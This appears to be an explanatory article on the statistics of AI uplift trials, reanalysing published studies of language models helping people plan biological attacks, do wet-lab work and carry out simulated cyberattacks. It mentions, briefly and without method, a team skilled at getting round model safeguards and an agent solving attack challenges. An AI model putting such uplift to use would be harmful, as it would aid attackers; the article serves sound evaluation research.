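# Confidence intervals and equivalence tests in trials of AI uplift on dangerous tasks

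## What an uplift trial measures, and why its true effect is rarely zero

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give volunteers a task, randomly choose which of them may use the system, and compare the two groups' results. This design, the randomised controlled trial, appears to date from the 1920s. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* describes its wide adoption since then in medicine, psychology and education. Uplift trials differ in their tasks, many of which stand in for dangerous work in biology or computer security, because the researchers want to know whether a model would help someone who intended harm.

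The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, lists several uses. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK government's AI institute uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses it, and has applied it to changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. For statistical purposes, uplift can be defined as the change in human performance on a task caused by access to an AI system, compared with access to only the other tools that participants may use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to misuse, counting only the ability to cause harm that a model adds to what conventional tools already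 provide. Uplift can be negative, because someone who trusts a confident wrong answer may do worse than someone who had only a search engine.

### How the trial runs

Before anyone starts work, the researchers write down who may take part, what the task is, and which outcome, called the endpoint, they will compare. The simplest endpoint is whether a participant completes the task before a deadline. The researchers then use a random number generator to assign each participant to one of two arms. Participants in the control arm can use the internet, including search engines and online manuals. Those in the AI arm can also use the AI system.

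Vaccaro and colleagues insist that the control arm have internet access, because without ordinary tools it would do artificially badly, and the comparison would count facts that anyone can look up as uplift. They also want a third condition in which the model attempts the task alone. Measuring uplift requires only the two human arms, but the third condition helps to show whether the people in the AI arm contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

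Volunteers differ in skill, patience and experience with chatbots. Random assignment leaves it to chance which arm gets the better people, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance tends to produce. Any gap beyond that comes from access to the system, provided that nobody in the control arm uses a chatbot and nothing else goes wrong. The trial estimates the true effect, which is the difference that would appear if an unlimited number of similar people attempted the task under each condition.

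### One result on three scales

Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm. Ten succeed in the control arm and fifteen in the AI arm.

The risk difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the control arm. Here it is 15% minus 10%, or 5 percentage points, which means five more successes for every hundred people with access to the system. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually a bad one.

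The risk ratio divides the same two rates, so 15% over 10% gives 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of ratio as the main measure and note that Anthropic has used it in its own uplift studies. It has no units, which makes it easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the baseline rate. A rise from 1% to 1.5% also gives a ratio of 1.5, although the increase is half a percentage point instead of five. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the divisor is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and interpret it as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This interpretation needs care in a small trial, because zero successes out of 100 do not prove that the true rate is zero, and a single success in the AI arm would be enough to produce an infinite ratio.

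The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 15 to 85 in the AI arm and 10 to 90 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 1.59. Many statistical models give their results as odds ratios, which readers easily mistake for risk ratios. The two agree closely only when success is rare. A risk ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.51 when the success rates are 1% and 1.5%, but to an odds ratio of 3 when they are 50% and 75%.

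### Standard error, p-value and the two errors

If the researchers ran the invented trial again with 200 new people, they would not get exactly ten and fifteen successes. The standard error describes how far the estimated difference would typically stray from one such repeat to the next. For a risk difference, the formula takes each arm's success rate times its failure rate, divides by the number of people in that arm, adds the two results and takes the square root:

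√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 0.047

That is 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the difference itself.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about the true effect that the data may contradict. Usually the null hypothesis is that the true difference is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. In the invented example, the observed difference of 5 points is 1.07 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.28. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors, so this result is not significant. *Principles and Guidelines* would use a stricter threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims.

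A p-value of 0.28 does not mean there is a 28% chance that the AI system makes no difference. The psychologist Jacob Cohen illustrated this mistake in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994) with a screening test for schizophrenia. About 2% of adults have the illness, and the test wrongly flags only 3% of those who do not, so a positive result is "significant" evidence against the hypothesis that a person is healthy. Yet if 1,000 people take the test, about 50 test positive, and 30 of those 50 are healthy. Cohen reports that 68 of 70 academic psychologists in one study made the same mistake.

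The test can go wrong by rejecting a true null hypothesis (a false alarm, or Type I error) or by failing to reject a false one (a missed effect, or Type II error). The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of false alarms to 5%. The rate of missed effects depends on the size of the true effect and the size of the trial. If the true success rates were 10% and 15%, a trial with 100 people per arm would miss the difference about four times in five. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed effect is worse than a false alarm, because the trial could miss a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold.

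### The case against an exact zero

Almost nobody who has thought about the usual null hypothesis, that an effect is exactly zero, believes it. In *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*, the statistician John Tukey (1991) called it foolish to ask whether the effects of two treatments differ, because they always do "for some decimal place". Cohen, who quotes this passage, named this hypothesis the "nil hypothesis" and held that it is always false outside a computer simulation.

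The idea is much older than either of them. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of papers on the subject, includes a 1938 passage in which Joseph Berkson reasoned that, with about 200,000 real observations, a standard test will reject practically any exact hypothesis. Berkson concluded that a test is no test at all if a statistician knows in advance how it will come out on a large sample. I. J. Good made the point in 1950 using the example of a die. No physical die is perfectly symmetrical, so whether it is loaded depends on what one means by "loaded".

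Put that way, the argument rests mostly on zero being a single point among infinitely many, which is not quite enough, because some things do have no effect on others. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a causal reason instead in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). Any human performance depends on many influences, so two groups would have exactly the same average only if every influence were equal in both or the differences cancelled out precisely. Meehl thought no psychologist or statistician would give this more than a negligible probability.

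*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) also describes data from a survey of 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, which Meehl and David Lykken had analysed in the 1960s. They compared 15 variables with one another, including birth order, father's occupation, religious preference and liking for school, and all 105 comparisons were statistically significant. When they split leisure activities and school clubs into separate items, they had 990 comparisons, of which 92% were significant. Even Lutheran groups differed from each other, with 58% of the students in one playing an instrument or singing, compared with 67% in another. Meehl called these real but mostly uninteresting associations the "crud factor". He stressed that they were facts about the population, not false positives. He also denied that they were always tiny, though he admitted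 that nobody knew their average size in any given field.

If the nil hypothesis is never true, rejecting it is never a mistake. Cohen credits Frank Schmidt with pointing out that the real false alarm rate is then 0%, not 5%, and that the only possible error is missing an effect.

### The same five points in a larger trial

The trouble shows up as soon as the invented trial grows. The test divides the observed difference by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Ten times as many people, with exactly the same success rates, give this:

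| People per arm | Successes, control arm | Successes, AI arm | Risk difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 5 points | 4.7 points | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 5 points | 1.5 points | 0.0007 |

The estimated uplift is the same in both rows, but the difference in precision changes the result from "not significant" to "significant". The change occurs at roughly 335 people per arm. Smaller differences need larger samples, so an observed rise from 10% to 11% would become significant at about 7,200 per arm. As *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* points out, a large enough sample is guaranteed to detect any effect, however irrelevant.

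Meehl complained in 1967 that this made things too easy for psychologists. They wanted to reject the null hypothesis, and more data made that more likely whether or not their theories had any merit. A developer who hopes to show that a model is safe wants a result that does not reject the null hypothesis, and a small trial will usually produce one.

The ordinary test still has some use. *The Earth is Flat* (2019), a blog post replying to this line of criticism, observes that researchers mostly use the test to learn the direction of an effect, which they often do not know beforehand. This applies to uplift trials, where access to a model could plausibly hurt performance. But knowing that the effect is positive does not tell researchers whether it is half a point or thirty points.

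### Whether randomisation changes the picture

The Minnesota students had been shaped by their families, churches and schools for about seventeen years before the survey, so it would be very surprising if groups with different histories matched exactly on anything. In a randomised trial, those histories cannot produce a systematic difference between the arms. Suppose that everyone in a trial gets the same laptop, and half of the laptops have a small sticker on the underside. The true effect of the sticker is zero, or too close to zero to matter. It would be statistically significant in one in twenty tests at the 0.05 level, even with a million participants.

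The critics of the nil hypothesis conceded much of this. Cohen allowed that testing it may be valid for randomised experiments, such as controlled clinical trials, but added that confidence intervals, which give a range for the effect, are more informative even there. Meehl wrote in 1990 that the crud factor does not apply to pure experiments. Lykken and several graduate students told him he was being too cautious, and he replied in a footnote that their case was strong but had not persuaded him. *In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test* goes further and denies that Cohen's claim about the null hypothesis is a good reason to give up the test.

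However, Meehl's exemption does not cover experiments whose interpretation depends on how the treatment interacts with a characteristic the participants already had. An uplift trial that reports its overall difference between arms is a pure experiment in his sense, but a trial whose conclusion depends on the system helping biology graduates more than other people is not, because the participants were not randomly assigned to study biology.

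Access to a language model changes how people spend their time on a task. They type questions instead of searching, take the steps in a different order, drop a dead end sooner, or get stuck in a new one because the model invented a detail. Each change raises or lowers somebody's chance of success. For the true effect to be exactly zero, the gains and losses across the population would have to cancel.

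Meehl made a similar argument in 1967, when his view of experiments was bolder than it later became. He held that nearly any manipulation worth including in an experiment will affect arousal, attention or motivation at least slightly, although he expected the departures from zero to be smaller than in survey data. His examples were a faint smell of peppermint that helps people memorise nonsense syllables and a messy room that makes them worse at solving problems. Examples like these are less convincing today, because *Principles and Guidelines* notes that large replication projects in psychology reproduced fewer than half of the published findings they tested. Smiley, Glazier and Shoda (2023), in *Null regions*, make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on such examples. They argue that an experimenter can hardly ever change only one thing. In an uplift trial, people in the AI arm get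 a model, but they may also enjoy its novelty, while people in the control arm may resent missing out.

A true effect of zero, or one indistinguishable from it, is believable in one situation, when the task is so hard that no participant could finish it with or without the system. Both true success rates are then practically zero, and so is the difference between them. That result would reflect the difficulty of the endpoint more than the model's capabilities.

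A safety decision depends little on who is right, because AI companies' promises concern the size of the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, where "significantly" presumably has its everyday sense. Their example of an effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase in performance. The invented trial with 1,000 people per arm produced a ratio of 1.5 with a p-value of 0.0007, which is very strong evidence of an effect, but the estimate is well short of fivefold. In a 1954 passage that *Everything Is Correlated* reprints, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann wrote that one usually wants to reject a hypothesis only if it is false "to an extent sufficient to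 matter".

To apply the principle, somebody has to name the smallest effect of concern, the least uplift that would change a safety decision. As a number in a test it is called the margin. Smiley and colleagues treat the questions that follow from it as separate tests, each with its own null hypothesis. An uplift trial can address three:

1. Is there any effect at all? The null hypothesis is an uplift of exactly zero.
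2. Is the uplift smaller than the margin? The null hypothesis is an uplift at least as large as the margin.
3. Is the uplift larger than the margin? The null hypothesis is an uplift no larger than the margin.

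## Trials that found no significant difference

The published uplift trials have mostly tested whether there is any effect at all, and researchers have usually found no significant one. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Six reported only non-significant results, and for four of those six the list has "no data" in place of an uplift ratio. Whether these six trials show that the models are safe depends on how large an uplift each trial could have missed.

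### What a non-significant result leaves open

In a 1995 note on clinical trials, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned that a trial that fails to find a difference has not shown that there is none.

A non-significant result is some evidence against an effect, but only to the extent that the trial was likely to detect it. In the invented trial with 100 people per arm, success rose from 10% to 15%, with a p-value of 0.28. Suppose that before the trial the true uplift was equally likely to be zero or 5 points. A trial of this size comes out non-significant 95% of the time if the uplift is zero and 81% of the time if it is 5 points, so someone who hears only that the result was non-significant should raise the probability of zero uplift from 50% to 54%. With 1,000 people per arm, the trial would miss a 5-point uplift only about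 8% of the time, and a non-significant result would raise the probability of zero uplift to 93%.

A confidence interval gives the sizes of effect that a trial has not ruled out. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repeated trials. It extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate in a large trial, and somewhat further in a very small one. The invented trial's interval runs from −4 to 14 points. Although the result is not significant, the data are compatible with an uplift of 14 points, which would more than double the control arm's success rate.

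Some trials publish no standard errors, but readers can still infer a minimum for the upper limit of the 95% interval. If a result is not significant in the usual two-sided test, zero lies inside the interval. If the interval is also symmetric around the estimate, it must reach at least as far above the estimate as zero lies below it, so it includes an uplift twice as large as the one observed. In the invented trial, a reader who knew only that the 5-point estimate was non-significant could work out that the data do not exclude 10 points.

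### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested models from the summer of 2023, so their result is now dated. They asked teams of three to play malicious actors planning a biological attack on paper. Each of four scenarios went to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had different language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other.

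The plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and those written without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64).

Mouton and colleagues printed every team's score, so anyone can compute the interval. The four internet-only scores run from 2.99 to 4.32, and the eight others from 1.98 to 5.11. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is 0.46 points. With so few teams, the multiplier is about 2.25 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from −1.25 to +0.80. Comparing teams only within the same scenario gives a slightly wider interval, from −1.4 to +1.0. Both calculations assume that team scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check with four teams in an arm.

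An uplift of 0.8 points would raise the average plan from 3.5, which falls between "untenable" and "problematic" on the study's scale, to 4.3, which is in the "problematic" band. The data are evidence against a model that turned hopeless plans into sound ones, since the "satisfactory" band starts at 7. They provide much less evidence about each model separately. The comparison for the model labelled LLM A has four teams in each group, and the interval runs from −1.8 to +2.0.

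RAND's report concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond [the models'] capability frontier" as assistants. Its abstract says instead that using the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack," which is accurate if the reader gives full weight to "measurably". The report acknowledges that inexpert participants or the artificial set-up could have produced a null result whatever the models were capable of, and it suggests using more researchers and more models to make a future test more sensitive.

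The study's measurements were also noisy, and scores apparently depended far more on who was on a team than on whether it had a model. Three extra teams, excluded from the main comparison, all had access to a model. Two of them, with little knowledge of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of any team. Judging by its chat logs, this seemed to be because it read the scientific literature diligently. Its plan also skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

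Later summaries leave out most of this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study in a comparison table as having 15 teams, no significant uplift and a p-value of 0.64, but that p-value comes from 12 teams.

### OpenAI's study and the Bonferroni correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month as the RAND report, tested 2023 versions of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the model and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Experts with model access got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students got the standard one. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.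 Graders who did not know which arm an answer came from scored it for accuracy, completeness and innovation on 10-point scales. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and summarised the study as finding "at most a mild uplift".

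The phrase "none was significant" depends on a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI ran fifty tests, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups. If the model had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dividing by fifty would lower the threshold to 0.001, which would keep the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

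Correcting for multiple outcomes makes a trial more likely to miss real effects. With 25 people per arm, an uncorrected one-sided test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from their average). At a corrected threshold of 0.001, the true difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. This is reasonable in most research, because the researcher wants to claim an effect and the correction makes that claim harder to support. A developer testing its own model for danger has the opposite incentive, and the more outcomes it measures and corrects for, the more easily it can report that nothing was significant.

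OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome and no correction for multiple comparisons had been applied. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated comparisons without a prior hypothesis and report whichever looks interesting, whereas OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that the model makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction hid a result that should have counted as significant, though probably by accident. Walsh (2024) describes this as the core objection to the study.

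Marcus is right about the main point. Average accuracy across tasks is the natural summary of the whole trial, and the other 49 or so questions are no reason to hold it to a stricter significance threshold. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had named this measure as the primary endpoint before collecting the data. He asks for a follow-up with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

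Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in an analysis of high scores, and compares this to five coins all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are much less independent than five coin tosses. If chance had put slightly weaker biologists in the control arm, that arm would probably have trailed on every task.

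He also points to the formulation task, where OpenAI counted how many experts reached an accuracy of at least 8 out of 10. One of 25 did so without the model and four of 25 with it, a fourfold increase. This is one task out of five, picked out after the results were in. The risk difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval of −6 to 31 points by Newcombe's method, which suits small counts better than the simple formula. The interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, which includes both a halving of the success rate and the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect.

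The footnote allows a rough calculation for the experts' average accuracy. If it refers to their 0.88-point uplift and to the one-sided test that OpenAI used elsewhere, the standard error is at most about 0.52 points, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval lies within −0.2 to +1.9 points. That would exclude an uplift of 2 points, although OpenAI presented the result as inconclusive.

"At most a mild uplift" is an odd way to report a non-significant test, because "at most" sets an upper limit on the effect, and that limit has to come from a confidence interval, not from a p-value above the threshold. OpenAI is more careful in the body of its text than in the headline. It warns that with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects, that nobody yet knows what size of increase would be dangerous, and that missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI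 also had reasons other than cost to keep the trial small, because each added participant learns something about biological threats.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that researchers report p-values both with and without the correction, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. This works because the correction changes only whether each result counts as significant. For example, the experts' 0.88-point advantage is the same whether the threshold is 0.05 or 0.001.

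### A laboratory pilot with ten people

Both of those studies tested planning and written answers, whereas *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a common procedure in biological research. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice, with brief help from an expert after getting stuck.

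How large the uplift looks depends on what counts as success:

| Endpoint | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | −16 to 73 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points | −31 to 60 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | −32 to 60 |

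The intervals again use Newcombe's method. The counts in the middle row come from the paper's participant-by-participant results. The paper's text gives the same totals but reports only one extra success in the control arm at the second attempt, while the individual results show two.

With only five people per arm, this trial was unlikely to find a significant difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value below 0.05 at this size only if the arms differ by at least four successes, for example none against four. A system that raised the success rate from 20% to 60% would be very concerning, but a trial this small would usually miss it.

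Romero-Severson and colleagues call their study a pilot, state that it was "not sufficiently powered to yield statistically significant results", and describe the data as consistent with uplift. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and researchers learn more by watching where participants go wrong. For instance, while developing the study, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

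Such observations can suggest where a safeguard would help, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how many more people would succeed with AI. Large differences between people make the interval wide, but it is still useful because its width is part of the finding. Size alone does not guarantee a significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, also found no significant difference.

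### Cyber trials

Meta tested Llama 3 405B, which other models have also long since surpassed. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with ordinary internet access, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both internet access and the model.

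Everyone worked without the model first, so this was not a randomised trial, and any difference between the two hours mixes the effect of the model with the effect of going second. Wan and colleagues mention that volunteers may have reused what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look better. Some also ran short of time in the second hour because it overlapped with their meetings, which would make the model look worse.

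With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and needed about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Wan and colleagues report that neither group's change was significant and attribute the novices' non-significant result to high variance in success rates. They published no standard errors with these figures, so the full interval cannot be computed. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, the interval's upper limit is at least double the estimate, so the data cannot exclude a 44% increase in the phases that novices complete. This calculation assumes that the comparison is unbiased and ignores any effect of the order of the two stages.

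Wan and colleagues state in a table of limitations that "only large effect sizes can be detected", but in the main text they call the uplift "negligible" for novices and experts alike. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general paper on the models, reports that both groups "demonstrated insignificant uplift". That phrase is defensible in the statistical sense, but most readers will take "insignificant" to mean "small", and an estimate of 22% with an unknown margin of error does not support that reading.

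*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised cyber trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were novices or had some technical background, because the institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level.

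On the easiest attack chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their estimates as "generally statistically insignificant" and summarise them as "limited evidence of uplift". "Limited evidence" can mean that the uplift was probably small or that the trial could not measure it well, and an estimate of 18 points fits only the second meaning. If that estimate was among the non-significant results, the data also do not rule out an uplift of 36 points, twice the estimate.

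On the two harder chains, almost nobody succeeded with or without AI, so those results provide little evidence about how much the models help with easier tasks.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. A further weakness is that they cover only people who finished, and AI access may have changed who finished. Random assignment made the two full arms comparable, but not the groups of finishers within them. A weak participant who barely finishes with AI's help raises the AI arm's average completion time, while the same person in the control arm would not have finished and would be left out of the comparison.

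The trial's models soon became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) retested the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, using models available in April 2026. The human participants had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program can now carry out attacks that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial.

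They did not run a new trial with human participants, so they have no new estimate of uplift to compare with the 18 points. But if people without AI still fail the harder challenges almost every time, and people with an agent need only start it and keep it running, the difference between the arms on those challenges could be close to 100 points. The challenges were easier than real attacks in that the target systems had known weaknesses and no defenders.

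## Confidence intervals for the size of the uplift

Few of the researchers who ran these trials published a confidence interval for the uplift, so readers have to reconstruct one from scores, counts or footnotes. Active Site, a research nonprofit, did publish intervals for every task in its summer 2025 laboratory trial, and it named its methods. The trial is a hard case for those methods because only nine of its 153 participants reached the main endpoint.

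### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, describes how novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

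An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read online forums but not post. The researchers blocked AI tools on this arm's devices and network. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Newer models are now more capable than all of these.

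The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (micropipetting), growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The primary endpoint was success at cell culture, cloning and virus production, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Participants submitted samples under coded identities, and two couriers with no role in the assessment mixed the samples across arms and passed them on. Staff then checked each sample against a numerical criterion. The researchers also made two late changes before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen either to favour a particular result. They lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial had ended, because they had supplied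 too little material for the original one. They also replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded.

### An interval for the difference

Five of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with four of the 77 in the AI arm (5.2%). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79. The one-sided p-value is 0.759, which means that if AI access made no difference, the AI arm would get at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time.

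METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. The trial's main comparison depends on the nine participants who succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If one fewer person had succeeded in the control arm and one more in the AI arm, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

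With a standard error of 3.8 points, the simplest 95% interval for the difference, the Wald interval, goes from −8.8 to +6.1 points. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated that the Wald interval contains the true value too rarely unless each arm has about 100 people or more. For arms of more than 30 people, they prefer Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used.

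Newcombe's method begins with a separate interval for each arm's success rate. For x successes among n people, the limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

The confidence interval for the success rate is 2.8% to 14.5% in the control arm and 2.0% to 12.6% in the AI arm. Both intervals extend further above the observed rate than below it, because a rate near zero has little room to be lower. In the AI arm, the interval extends 7.4 points above the observed rate and 3.2 points below it.

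The next step combines the two arms. Uplift would be larger than it looked if the AI arm had been unlucky (by up to 7.4 points) and the control arm lucky (by up to 3.7 points). Simply adding these distances would exaggerate the uncertainty, because chance is unlikely to push both arms to their limits at once. Newcombe's method therefore squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(7.4² + 3.7²) = 8.3

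Adding 8.3 to the estimate of −1.4 gives an upper limit of +6.9 points. For the lower limit, combining the distances of 3.2 and 7.9 points in the same way gives 8.5, and subtracting this from the estimate gives −9.9. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about ten fewer successes per hundred people with AI access to about seven more.

### The effects that the data do not reject

The usual significance test checks the data against an uplift of zero, but a statistician can test any other value in the same way. A 95% confidence interval is the set of values that such a test does not reject at the 0.05 level. The statistical guide *Confidence intervals for Proportions* extends this agreement to null hypotheses other than zero, but cautions that some methods of calculating intervals do not satisfy it.

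Koopman's method, which Hong and colleagues used for the risk ratio, follows this principle directly. Take the hypothesis that AI access doubles the success rate. Many pairs of rates would fit, such as 1% and 2% or 20% and 40%. The method finds the pair that agrees best with the observed counts, which is 3.9% and 7.8%. It then works out how many standard errors separate the trial's results from that hypothesis. The answer is about 1.5, for a p-value of 0.14, so the data do not reject a doubling. Repeating this for other ratios gives the following:

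| Hypothetical risk ratio | Best-fitting rate, control arm | Best-fitting rate, AI arm | Two-sided p-value | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6% | 1.9% | 0.02 | No |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 3.9% | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.79 (observed) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.72 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0.14 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.06 | Yes |
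| 3 | 2.9% | 8.6% | 0.03 | No |

The p-value falls to exactly 0.05 at ratios of 0.24 and 2.62, which are the limits that Hong and colleagues report.

The p-values in the table show that some values inside the interval are more compatible with the data than others, although people often treat them all as equally compatible. The observed counts are about five times more probable if the true rates match the observed ones than if the true ratio is 2.62. Compatibility also changes gradually at the limit, so a ratio of 2.7, which is outside the interval, fits the data almost as well as a ratio of 2.6, which is inside.

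The intervals for the difference and the ratio can also seem to contradict each other. Before anyone knew the trial's results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity experts, to predict what percentage of participants would complete the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for the ratio includes 2.25, even though its interval for the difference excludes 15 points.

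This happens because the forecasters expected far more people to succeed in both arms. If the true ratio were 2.25, the success rates that best fit the trial's data would be about 3.6% and 8.0%, which are less than 5 percentage points apart. METR gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. With a control rate of 6.6%, a difference that large would require a ratio of 3.3. Anyone who quotes a ratio or a difference from a trial like this should also give the control arm's success rate.

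### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval that contains the true ratio over repeated trials, which Fagerland and colleagues call the coverage probability. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.24 and 2.62.

The difference matters because several valid methods can give different 95% intervals for the same data. A simpler method, based on logarithms, gives 0.22 to 2.83 for this trial, which contains Koopman's interval and extends a little further on each side. If each interval had exactly a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, there would be zero probability that the ratio lies between 2.62 and 2.83, which nothing in the data could justify.

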